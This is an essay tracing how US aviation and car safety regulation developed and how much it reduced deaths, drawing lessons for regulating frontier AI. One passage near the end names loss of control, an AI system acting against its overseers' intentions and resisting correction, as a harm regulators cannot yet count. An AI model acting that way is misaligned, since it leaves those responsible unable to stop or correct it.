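# How cars and aircraft were made safer, and what that suggests for regulating AI

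## How cars and aircraft came under safety rules

Cars and aircraft are the usual examples of dangerous machines that became safer under regulation. Both entered general use in the early twentieth century with almost no rules on how to build them, and both killed people often. Both are now far safer, even though people use them more. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft, airlines and pilots, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars and can order recalls. The agencies grew out of laws passed forty years apart. The FAA must approve an aircraft design before the aircraft can carry passengers, whereas carmakers themselves declare that a new model meets the standards.

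AI company heads and legislators now cite these regimes. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, named the FAA as a model in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Senator Richard Blumenthal has called for AI incident reports like those the FAA collects, according to his office's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*.

Most such proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers often define these models by the computing power used to train them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations counts as a "frontier developer", according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about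 four months to reach that number.

### Aviation: an industry that asked for rules

Orville Wright made the first sustained powered flight on 17 December 1903, and for more than twenty years afterwards no federal law governed who could fly or what aircraft they could use. Most pilots had only a magnetic compass for navigation, so they flew at 200 to 500 feet and followed roads and railway lines. Bonfires lit landing fields at night. Fatal accidents "were routine", according to the FAA's *Brief History*.

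The first death in an airplane crash came in 1908, when a propeller problem brought down a plane flown by Orville Wright and killed his passenger. The first formal accident investigation followed in 1912, but nobody had the power to make builders or pilots act on the findings. Much of the flying the public saw in those years was barnstorming, which meant stunt shows at county fairs. Barnstorming led to 179 accidents and 85 deaths in 1923 alone, according to Aleksandar Bauranov's 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*.

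The aviation industry itself pressed for rules. A 1925 law let the Post Office pay private airlines to carry mail, which gave them the prospect of a steady income and a reason to consider carrying passengers. Manufacturers hoped to sell to a growing market, but few people would pay to fly if they thought they were likely to be killed. A federal certificate might reassure these potential passengers.

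Some people in aviation opposed federal regulation. Barnstormers expected licensing to put them out of business. Other opponents, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, distrusted government interference or wanted to leave the matter to the states. President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board to study the question. The board favoured federal safety regulation, and Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926.

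The Act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, enforcing air traffic rules and investigating accidents. It also required him to foster air commerce and to set up and maintain airways and navigation aids. The industry got beacons and radio at public expense as well as regulation, which helps explain its enthusiasm. But the same office now had to both promote and police aviation, which caused trouble within ten years.

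William P. MacCracken Jr., a Chicago lawyer and wartime flight instructor who had helped write the Act, took charge of the department's new Aeronautics Branch and issued the first regulations on 31 December 1926, seven months after the signing. Aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce now needed a licence and an identification number, and their pilots and mechanics needed licences. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, those who applied by 1 May 1927 could carry on as before until July, and those who failed to apply faced a $500 fine. The branch began approving designs at the same time, and Aircraft Type Certificate No. 1 went to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane. MacCracken offered the first federal pilot licence to Orville Wright, who replied that he no longer flew and did not need a licence to prove he had been first. MacCracken then took it himself in April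 1927.

The next reforms followed crashes. In March 1931 a wooden wing failed on a Fokker airliner over Kansas, killing everyone aboard, including Knute Rockne, the University of Notre Dame's football coach and a national celebrity. The Department of Commerce had kept its accident reports from the public, but the outcry over Rockne's death forced it to release them.

Four years later a DC-2 crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The department investigated and blamed the airline. A Senate committee blamed the department, which ran the navigation aids on the route and so had been judging its own work. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved aviation from the department to an independent authority and assigned accident investigations to a separate three-member Air Safety Board. That separation lasted until 1940, when President Franklin Roosevelt split the authority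 in two and investigations went to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules and regulated the airlines' economic affairs.

On 30 June 1956 a United Air Lines airliner and a Trans World Airlines airliner collided above the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board the two planes. Both crews were flying under visual rules, which leave pilots to watch for and avoid other traffic. US air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, and the government had done little about the risk of collision. Congress did not act until August 1958, after two more collisions that spring, each between an airliner and a military jet. It passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the Federal Aviation Agency, an independent body responsible for civil aviation safety.

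On 1 April 1967 the agency became part of the new Department of Transportation and took its present name, the Federal Aviation Administration. On the same day accident investigation passed to a new body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which neither writes the rules nor runs air traffic control. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

Because airlines cross borders, they needed international rules as well as national ones. In December 1944, 52 countries signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago. The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that began work in 1947. ICAO adopts minimum standards on matters such as airworthiness, crew licences and accident investigation, and each member state either writes them into its own law or notifies ICAO of the differences. ICAO does not certify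 aircraft or license pilots itself. States that meet the minimum standards recognise one another's certificates, so an airline does not need a new approval for its aircraft in every country it serves.

### Cars: from the driver to the vehicle

Road safety was handled differently. Herbert Hoover, who as Secretary of Commerce was MacCracken's superior when the department began to inspect aircraft, had also convened a national conference on street and highway safety in December 1924. The conference mainly produced model traffic law for the states to adopt, and car design was still left to the manufacturers.

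That remained the pattern for forty years. Safety campaigners spoke of the "three Es", engineering, enforcement and education, but they mostly used "engineering" to mean the design of roads. States licensed drivers, police fined them and safety councils urged them to drive carefully. Carmakers supported these campaigns, which blamed drivers for crashes. The approach made some sense, since driver error plays a part in most crashes, but it didn't explain why some people survived crashes that killed others.

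Hugh De Haven came to that question as a trainee pilot in the First World War, when he survived a mid-air collision with severe internal injuries, which he blamed on the buckle of his safety belt. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. They had landed on things that gave way by a few inches, such as soft earth or a metal roof, and he calculated that a body could withstand about 200 times the force of gravity for an instant if the load was spread widely enough. He later ran a research programme on crash injuries at Cornell University.

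John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, tested the effects of sudden stops on himself. In December 1954 he rode a rocket sled at 632 miles an hour and stopped in 1.4 seconds, with a peak load of about 46 times the force of gravity. He was strapped in, and he recovered. Car crashes were also killing many airmen, and from 1955 Stapp held yearly conferences on them that brought together carmakers' engineers and medical researchers.

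William Haddon, a public health physician, generalized these findings. He argued that injury occurs when energy reaches the body in amounts or at rates that tissue cannot withstand, so safety policy should control that energy. A person who goes from speed *v* to rest over a distance *d* undergoes an average deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*). At 30 miles an hour, a belted occupant who comes to rest over two feet, as the front of the car crumples and the belt stretches, experiences about 15 g. An unbelted occupant whose chest stops within two inches against a rigid dashboard experiences about 180 g. For the same speed and the same driver error, the design of the car affects the deceleration by changing the stopping distance.

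Haddon also considered the person, the vehicle and the surroundings before, during and after a crash. That makes nine places to intervene, and the older campaigns had concentrated on one of them, the driver before the crash.

Researchers had known much of this for a decade when Ralph Nader, a 31-year-old lawyer, brought it to the public. His *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, accused carmakers of putting style ahead of safety. Its most famous chapter attacked the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair, though a federal study in 1972 found that the car handled no worse than its contemporaries. Nader's wider charge, that hard dashboards and rigid steering columns were killing people who could have survived, fits what De Haven and Stapp had measured. General Motors, the Corvair's maker, drew far more attention to the book by hiring private detectives to investigate Nader. The company's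 president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966.

Road crashes were by then killing about 50,000 Americans a year. President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, and pointed out that over the recent Labor Day weekend 29 American servicemen had died in Vietnam and 614 Americans had died in car accidents. The act let the federal government set compulsory safety standards for new vehicles. Haddon became the first director of the National Highway Safety Bureau, which administered the standards, and in 1970 Congress turned the bureau into NHTSA.

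The Act did not require anyone to approve a car before it went on sale in the United States. In European countries, by contrast, a maker must get a national authority's approval for each new type of car before selling it. Under a United Nations agreement of 1958, participating countries accept one another's approvals of components such as lamps and brakes. From 1970, the European Economic Community built up a common system for approving whole vehicles.

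### How long the rules took

The first federal aviation law came in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight. Cars went 58 years between the 1908 launch of Ford's Model T, the first car that ordinary Americans bought in large numbers, and the 1966 Safety Act. Both figures depend on which events are chosen. Counting from 1886, when Karl Benz patented his motor car, would stretch the delay for cars to 80 years, and states had traffic laws long before Congress turned to vehicle design.

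Aviation got its first rules in 1926, before it had a mass market, when scheduled passenger flying had barely begun. When Johnson signed the 1966 Safety Act, Americans already had more than 90 million registered vehicles, which the car industry had sold without a federal safety certificate. Public attitudes to risk may account for part of the difference. Bauranov cites research by the engineer Chauncey Starr and the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that people tolerate voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as those others impose on them. One inference from this research is that airlines needed public trust more than carmakers did, because drivers feel in charge of a car while passengers have no say in how a pilot flies. That inference fits the way the two industries behaved.

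Congress moved faster once an event had caught public attention. The 1938 Act came seven years after Rockne's death and three years after Cutting's. The 1958 Act came just over two years after the Grand Canyon collision, and the 1966 Safety Act came just over nine months after Nader's book. The Air Commerce Act is the exception, since no single crash prompted it.

### The mechanisms

These laws, together with the courts, state governments and private bodies, produced the following mechanisms:

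- Equipment standards, many of them performance standards: rules that say what result a product must achieve in a stated test, not how the maker must build it. US carmakers meet them by self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product complies and the regulator checks samples after sale.
- Crash tests with public ratings, which let buyers compare cars.
- Type certification, a regulator's approval of an aircraft design before any aircraft of that design may carry passengers.
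- Delegation, in which the maker's own employees, or private bodies, carry out checks on the regulator's behalf.
- Licences for pilots, drivers and mechanics.
- Liability and insurance, through which those responsible for harm pay for it.
- Accident investigation by a body separate from the regulator.
- Reporting of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.
- Recalls, in which a carmaker must notify owners of a safety defect and remedy it free of charge, and airworthiness directives, binding orders to correct an unsafe condition in every aircraft of an affected design.

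## How much safer travel became, and how much regulation contributed

Cars and airliners both became much safer after governments began to regulate them, but airliners improved far more. To measure the gain, researchers divide deaths by exposure, the amount of use. Road statisticians usually count deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. For airlines, Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), prefers deaths per passenger boarding, because that gives a passenger's chance of dying on a flight.

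### The record on the road

In 1966, when Congress passed the Safety Act, 50,894 people died on American roads, or 5.50 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. The risk of death per mile fell by 80% in 59 years. Americans drove about 3.6 times as far in 2025 as in 1966, so at the 1966 rate about 183,000 people would have died in 2025.

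Nearly all of that improvement happened more than a decade ago. The rate was already down to 1.10 in 2011. In 2020 driving fell by 11 percent but deaths rose by 7 percent, which pushed the rate up by 21 percent. Deaths have fallen every year since 2021, but the 2025 total was still 3 percent higher than in 2015, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). The latest official figures, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half*, are 16,750 deaths from January to June 2026 and a rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles, down from 1.05 a year earlier. The second half of the year is usually deadlier, so the rate for all of 2026 will probably be above 1.02.

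### The record in the air

Barnett has updated his airline figures several times, most recently with Jan Reig Torra. The table compares their worldwide results, as reported in MIT News' *Study*, with US road deaths over the same periods. The road figures are pooled from the FHWA's yearly deaths and mileage.

| Period | Airlines worldwide: boardings per death | US roads: deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
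|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | 4.12 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.82 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.86 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 1.48 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 1.14 |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.26 |

Between the first period and the last, flying became about 39 times safer (13.7 million divided by 350,000), and American roads became about 3.3 times safer. The risk of flying roughly halved every decade.

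Some claims overstate the gain, including one that flying has become a thousand times safer since the 1970s. That would mean one death per 350 million boardings. IATA's *Annual Review 2026* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, puts traffic in 2025 at nearly five billion travellers, which at that rate would mean about 14 deaths a year worldwide. Even the safest countries do not reach that level. Barnett sorted countries into three groups by their safety records, and in the safest two groups the risk in 2018–22 was about one death per 80 million boardings. That is about 230 times better than the world average in 1968–77, and the comparison favours the claim because it sets the safest countries now against all countries then.

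In 2025 airlines had eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 38.7 million flights, up from seven accidents and 244 deaths in 2024, according to IATA (2026). IATA's measure of fatality risk nearly tripled, from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights. Two crashes, of an Air India flight and a PSA Airlines flight, accounted for over 77 percent of the deaths, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*. Dividing the deaths by the year's travellers gives roughly one death per 12.7 million, close to the average for 2018–22. One crash can double a year's figure, so averages over several years are more useful. *Flying safer than ever*, by the aviation data company Cirium, reports that an average of 680 passengers were killed each year in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and about 137 in the five years to 2024.

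### How NHTSA estimates lives saved

Death rates alone do not show why travel became safer. Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, made the most thorough attempt to find the cause for cars in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2015). He estimated that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012.

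Kahane started from the effectiveness of each device. Since 1975 NHTSA had published 82 evaluations based on real crashes, typically comparing vehicles built just before and just after a model received a device. In these evaluations, an energy-absorbing steering column, which gives way under the driver's chest, reduced driver deaths in frontal collisions with another vehicle by an estimated 12.1 percent. A lap-and-shoulder belt cut the remaining risk by 42 percent, and a frontal airbag cut what was left by another 25.3 percent.

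He then used the federal census of fatal crashes, which begins in 1975, to identify which devices each vehicle had. From the actual deaths, he calculated how many people would have died in the same vehicles without the devices. If *N* people died in vehicles whose devices have effectiveness *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃, the number without them is *N* / [(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)(1 − *e*₃)]. In his example, 381 belted drivers die in 1999 cars with all three devices. Dividing 381 by 0.879 × 0.58 × 0.747 gives 1,000 deaths in cars with 1960 technology and no belts in use. The devices therefore saved 619 drivers, of whom the column saved 121, the belt 369 and the airbag 129. Subtracting the devices in a different order would change each one's share but not the total.

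Kahane did this for every fatal case on file and extended the estimates back to 1960. The estimated number of lives saved each year grew from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of the 613,501 lives saved, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact*. Almost everyone saved was inside a car or light truck, and only 2,935 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

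Kahane's total counts lives saved by safety technologies, whoever was responsible for them. It includes the effects of equipment that carmakers fitted before any standard required it, such as stronger door locks, which they had largely finished introducing by 1968. It also includes the effects of improvements that no standard ever required, such as pretensioners, which pull a belt tight at the start of a crash. Kahane compared the real world with one in which no carmaker ever improved on the cars of 1955. Cars would have become safer than that even without the 1966 Act, so the rules themselves saved fewer than 613,501 lives.

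An earlier report, *Cost Per Life Saved by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 2004), came closer to isolating the effect of the rules. It counted mainly devices that standards required and that added to the price of a vehicle. These devices accounted for about 253,000 of the 328,551 lives that Kahane at the time estimated all safety technologies had saved up to 2002, or 77 percent. That share is only a rough guide, because the report also left out some equipment for other reasons, including child seats, which parents buy separately.

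The required devices added $189.8 billion to the price of new vehicles from 1968 to 2002, in 2002 dollars, or $750,782 per life saved. In 2002 alone, the cost per life saved was $544,482. At the time, the Department of Transportation considered up to $3 million per life acceptable. Kahane left out the extra fuel that heavier cars burn, which would raise the cost, and the injuries that the devices prevented, which would make them better value. The standards would have met the department's threshold even if they had saved only about a quarter of the lives he counted.

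### What else made the roads safer

Deaths per mile were falling long before the federal government set any standard for cars. The FHWA's rate fell from 21.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1923 to 4.92 in 1961, or about 3.7 percent a year, compared with about 2.7 percent a year from 1966 to 2025. On the trend alone, the 1966 Safety Act does not appear to have sped up the decline.

The trend is weak evidence, though. The rate had stopped falling by 1961 and rose by 12 percent over the next five years, as the first of the baby boomers learned to drive. There is also no reason to expect the gains from the first paved roads and traffic signals to repeat indefinitely. Kahane's estimate does not rely on a trend, because he built it from individual crashes and device evaluations.

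Kahane found that other causes reduced deaths about as much as safer vehicles and greater seat belt use did. Deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles and greater belt use alone would have cut the rate to 44 percent of its 1960 level, and the other causes alone would have cut it to 43 percent. Multiplying the two gives the 19 percent that remained.

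Vehicle technology and other changes reduced risk at different times. By 1975 vehicle technology had reduced it by less than 10 percent, because many older cars were still on the road and few people wore belts. Most of the early improvement came from other changes. The interstate highways opened, the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous years, and more women, who have fewer fatal crashes, were driving. The fuel shortage and the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour followed. Deaths fell by 16 percent between 1973 and 1974, far too fast for changes in the cars to be the cause. After 1983 most of the improvement came from vehicles. By 2012 the risk due to vehicles had halved, while the index for everything else had fallen only from 51 to 43.

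Even the vehicle half depended heavily on laws about drivers. The sharpest rise in lives saved, from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, came when states began to require people to wear belts that had been in their cars for years. Kahane counts those lives under vehicle technology, but saving them took both the federal standard that put belts in cars and the state laws that got people to wear them.

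The effects of drink-driving law and emergency medicine are harder to separate out. Drunk driving accounted for more than 40 percent of road deaths in 1984 and 31 percent in 2012. If deaths from other causes had stayed the same, that change would have cut the total by about 13 percent, which is substantial but much smaller than the effect of vehicle technology over the same years. Kahane gives no separate figure for medicine. The death rate also depends heavily on drivers. It jumped in 2020, although Americans had practically the same cars and the same standards as in 2019.

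### Peltzman's objection

In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of the standards. A safer car makes a crash less dangerous for the driver, who then has less reason to slow down or pay attention. Occupants might then crash more often but be more likely to survive, while pedestrians would face more risk with no added protection.

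Peltzman fitted an equation to US death rates from 1947 to 1965, using income, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the number of young drivers and the cost of accidents to explain them. He then used it to project what death rates would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the standards. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the new devices, but his projection was close to the actual rate, so he concluded that virtually all of the devices' benefit had been offset. The yearly data also suggested that fewer occupants and more pedestrians had died than he projected, as his theory implied, although a comparison between states did not show this.

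Leon Robertson, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, replied that Peltzman had included vehicles that the standards did not cover. Motorcycle deaths, for instance, had risen because more people were riding. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber reworked Peltzman's analysis using a different but equally reasonable form of the equation, and estimated that the standards had saved lives, where he had found no effect. In a separate study that year, Robert Crandall and Graham found some sign of riskier driving, but far too little to cancel the benefit of the standards.

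Kahane's later figures suggest another reason why Peltzman found no effect. By 1972 vehicle technologies were preventing only about 5 percent of the occupant deaths that would otherwise have happened, about a quarter of what the engineers had expected. An effect that small could easily be missed in seven yearly totals, especially when the driving population was changing quickly. Peltzman may well have been right that the standards had not visibly changed the national death rate by 1972, but wrong to blame drivers for it.

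Kahane's work does not settle whether belted drivers are more likely to crash. NHTSA measured the effectiveness of belts largely by comparing people in the same crash, which shows only who survived it. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav addressed the question in 2003 by following states as they adopted belt laws. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths overall, though by less than NHTSA had assumed, and did not significantly increase deaths among people outside the car.

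Some studies do support Peltzman. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers braked and accelerated harder. A 1995 study of police reports in Virginia found more aggressive driving in cars with airbags. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working and may adjust to them, but they are less likely to adjust to a safer steering column, since few know what kind they have. On balance, the evidence favours the view that riskier driving cancels part of the benefit, and that the size of this effect varies by device. Kahane's total would then be somewhat too high, but most of it would remain.

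### Countries that did better

Road deaths in several other rich countries fell much further than in the United States. By 2007, deaths per kilometre driven had fallen to about a sixth of their 1970 level in Japan and a little over a quarter in the United States. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher who had worked for General Motors, found that total deaths fell between 1979 and 2002 by 16 percent in the United States, 46 percent in Britain, 50 percent in Canada and 51 percent in Australia.

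Evans argued that American policy had concentrated on vehicles and neglected how people drive. The timing of seat belt laws fits his argument, since the Australian state of Victoria required people to wear belts in 1970 and no American state did so until New York in 1984. Totals like his don't adjust for how much driving grew in each country, but the Japanese figures do, and they support the same conclusion.

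What the countries did about seat belts, speed and alcohol explains the difference better than how they approved cars. Europe's system of approval before sale does not explain it, because Canada relies on self-certification, as the United States does, and Canadian deaths still halved. Canadians also bought many of the same models as Americans.

### Why flying improved

Nobody has produced an estimate for aviation comparable to Kahane's. Fatal airline crashes are too rare for a before-and-after comparison of each device, and a new device often arrives with new training and procedures. Barnett measured outcomes more than causes, but he credits a combination of collision avoidance systems and other technology, extensive training, and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB.

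The usual rival explanations are radar and jet engines, which are more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. Both probably prevented many crashes, but they came too early to explain most of the 39-fold gain. By 1968, when Barnett's series begins, jets already dominated airline travel and radar control was well established in the richer countries. The effects of later technology are harder to separate from those of regulation. In 1987, for example, Congress required large airliners to carry collision avoidance systems, which the FAA had spent years helping to develop.

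Comparing countries is a better test of how much regulation contributed. In 2018–22, passengers in the group of countries with the worst safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the group with the best. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so aircraft design cannot account for most of the gap. Differences in training, maintenance, airports and government oversight could explain it, and all of these cost money that poorer countries lack.

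Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit also had fewer accidents in 2025, with 0.98 per million flights against 2.55 for other airlines, according to ITTN. Well-run airlines are more likely to seek an audit, so part of that difference would exist without the audits. Oversight plausibly made flying safer, and that fits the gap between countries, but no one can estimate the size of the effect the way Kahane did for seat belts.

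### Whether anyone could measure this for AI

All these estimates needed a harm that people agreed to count. Deaths come close, but sources define them differently. For 2023, the FHWA gives 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, while the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 1.38 because the council also counts later deaths and deaths off public roads. Counts of broader categories, such as accidents, differ much more. For 2025, IATA counted 51 airline accidents and 394 deaths, while ICAO counted 85 accidents and 387 deaths, according to Попов (2026), *Количество авиакатастроф в 2025 году сократилось на 13%*, a report for the Russian broadcaster Vesti.

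AI has no such agreed harm to count. AI harm can mean fraud, bad medical advice, cyberattacks or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. No official count covers any of these across the industry. A rise in reported incidents could mean more harm, more use or more attention from journalists.

Measuring exposure is a smaller problem, at least in principle, because AI companies know how many requests their models handle and how long their agents run. But they do not report this to a public body on a common basis, and nobody can count all the use of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Requests also vary in risk far more than miles do. Asking for a recipe carries much less risk than giving an agent access to a company's bank account. Robotaxis are an exception, since their operators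 can count both miles and crashes.

A regulator could still build a useful measure of a narrow, frequent harm. For example, it might require companies to report unauthorised payments per million transactions by AI agents, then compare the rate before and after a new safeguard. NHTSA evaluated belts and steering columns in a similar way. Evaluations of AI safeguards would have to be much faster, because AI companies replace their leading models within months. NHTSA published its estimate of the lives saved through 2002 only in 2004, 36 years after the first standards took effect.

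Kahane's method would not work for a catastrophe that has never happened. Kahane could estimate how effective seat belts were because tens of thousands of people died on the roads every year, some wearing belts and some not. AI regulators cannot wait for a similar record of disasters before deciding which safeguards against loss of control to require, so they would have to rely on tests, analysis of designs and near misses.

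## Equipment standards for cars

Most of the devices in Kahane's estimates, from steering columns to seat belts, fall under NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Standard 208, on protecting occupants in a crash, accounts for 73 percent of the 22,999 lives that NHTSA credited its standards with saving in 2002, according to the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). Standards can also be slow to take effect. Standard 208 did not require airbags in every new car until September 1997, though the government first proposed them in 1969.

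### From proposal to penalty

The governing law, *§ 30111. Standards*, requires each standard to be practicable, serve a real safety need, and be worded objectively.

"Practicable" covers more than engineering. *The Meaning of Practicability and the Vehicle Safety Act* (Jones, 1988), written by NHTSA's then chief counsel, summarises the court decisions on the word. The agency may require technology that nobody has yet developed, but it must study the cost and consider whether the public will accept the result. In 1972 a court found that NHTSA had not adequately studied whether makers of retreaded tires could meet a new standard, or whether the standard might destroy their industry.

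The main definition of "objective" comes from *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. The court held that a compliance test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that the results must come from instruments rather than opinion.

To make a standard, NHTSA publishes a proposal and invites public comments. It then issues a final rule that responds to the main comments and sets a compliance date. Carmakers and others can ask the agency to reconsider, or can challenge the rule in court before they have to comply. A rule on stability control for heavy vehicles took just over three years from proposal to final text, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Negotiated Rulemaking*. That excludes the research beforehand and the time manufacturers get to retool.

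A typical crash standard contains a performance requirement and a test procedure. The maker chooses the design and attaches a label to each vehicle certifying that it complies. NHTSA later buys samples from dealers and has laboratories test them. If a model fails, the maker must recall it and may have to pay a civil penalty. In 2025, the penalty could reach about $28,000 per vehicle and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

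The objectivity condition is important because carmakers certify their own cars. A carmaker needs to know that the government's test will give the same result as its own.

### A crash test and an unreliable dummy

The first version of Standard 208, in 1967, required seat belts, but few people wore them. According to the record before the Sixth Circuit, use was 20 to 30 percent for lap belts and 1 to 5 percent for lap and shoulder belts together. The agency therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect occupants without requiring them to do anything. The two main kinds were airbags and automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant as the door closes.

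The test for passive restraints was a crash into a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour, with dummies in the front seats. Instruments in each dummy measured the forces on it, and the car passed if the readings stayed below set limits. In the version that applied to most cars in the early 1990s, the chest's acceleration could not exceed 60 g for more than three thousandths of a second, and the load on each thigh could not exceed 2,250 pounds.

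The limit for the head used a formula called the head injury criterion. An average deceleration of *a* (in g) over *T* seconds gives a score of *T* × *a*²·⁵. The official score is the highest for any interval up to a maximum length. At that time the maximum was 36 thousandths of a second and the limit was 1,000, so a steady 60 g for the full interval would just fail, with a score of 1,004. Doubling the time doubles the score, but doubling the deceleration multiplies it by 5.7, because brief, violent blows do the most damage.

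Chrysler, Ford and other makers challenged the standard in court. They argued that airbags were not ready and that the agency could require only existing technology. The Sixth Circuit rejected both arguments, noting that General Motors had announced plans to fit passive protection to all its 1975 cars. But the court ruled for the makers on the test dummy. Its specifications allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and left similar latitude in the chest. The same car could therefore pass with one dummy and fail with another, even though both dummies met the specifications.

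NHTSA had admitted that the dummy was incomplete and called it the best available. It promised not to penalise a maker if a car failed the test because of differences between dummies. The court said this left compliance to the agency's judgement. It ordered NHTSA to specify a proper dummy and to delay the passive-restraint requirement until a reasonable time afterwards. Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that the agency could make the industry help develop the test along with the airbag.

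NHTSA issued detailed specifications for a better dummy in 1973, and its process for approving new ones became much stricter. *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies* (Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, 2005) describes how agency engineers take several dummies apart and check each piece against published drawings. They then strike the head, neck, chest and knees in standard ways, and repeat the tests on dummies from different manufacturers. For a new lower leg, they set the acceptable range at 10 percent either side of the average response. They run sled and full crash tests last because these cost the most, and they may have to repeat earlier stages if they find a fault at any point.

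### The interlock and the Supreme Court

The court's ruling left one alternative in force for the 1974 models, an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Ford had championed the idea, and it entered the standard after Ford officials met with President Richard Nixon. Mashaw and Harfst report that supporters estimated interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year. But drivers hated them, and in 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring them. Congress also banned any belt warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds, and gave itself a veto over future passive-restraint rules.

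The passive-restraint rule then changed with each new Secretary of Transportation. William Coleman suspended it in 1976 because he expected the public to resist, and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars instead. Brock Adams restored it in 1977, to be phased in over the 1982 to 1984 model years. NHTSA rescinded it in 1981, under President Ronald Reagan.

NHTSA still believed that airbags worked. It had expected carmakers to put them in 60 percent of new cars, but the makers now planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent, most of which owners could easily detach. The agency concluded that the rule might cost $1 billion and save few lives.

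Insurers sued and won in the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983). All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags. By five votes to four, the Court also found that the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly. An automatic belt, unlike an ordinary one, keeps working until someone detaches it, so it protects people who would forget to buckle up. The Court held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for removing a rule, just as it must for making one, but it did not order NHTSA to require airbags.

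A new rule in 1984 required passive restraints in 10 percent of each maker's cars from September 1986, then 25 percent, 40 percent and all cars from September 1989. NHTSA's *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2016) shows how the agency favoured airbags without requiring them. During the phase-in, the agency counted a car as one and a half cars if it protected the driver without any kind of belt and the front passenger by any automatic means. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers lobbied for belt laws and many states passed them, but too few met the rule's conditions. In 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats.

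### Airbags that killed

By then airbags had begun to kill people in crashes they would otherwise have survived. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) lists 158 confirmed deaths of this kind up to April 2000: 92 children, 60 drivers and six adult passengers. It estimates that airbags saved 5,303 people over roughly the same period. They saved about 75 drivers for each driver they killed, but only about eight front passengers for each one they killed.

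The victims were all very close to the airbag when it opened. Eighteen were infants in rear-facing seats, which put a baby's head next to the dashboard. Most of the older children were unbelted and slid forward when the driver braked. An airbag has to fill before the occupant reaches the steering wheel or dashboard, so it pushes hardest at the start.

The compliance test had missed this danger because it used a dummy the size of an average man in a normal seating position. It also required the airbag to protect that dummy unbelted at 30 miles an hour, which encouraged makers to use powerful airbags. Makers' design choices also contributed to the danger. They could have set the driver's airbag deeper in the steering wheel, farther from the chest, but few cars had this feature in the early 1990s. Almost half of the 1997 and 1998 models that NHTSA surveyed had it.

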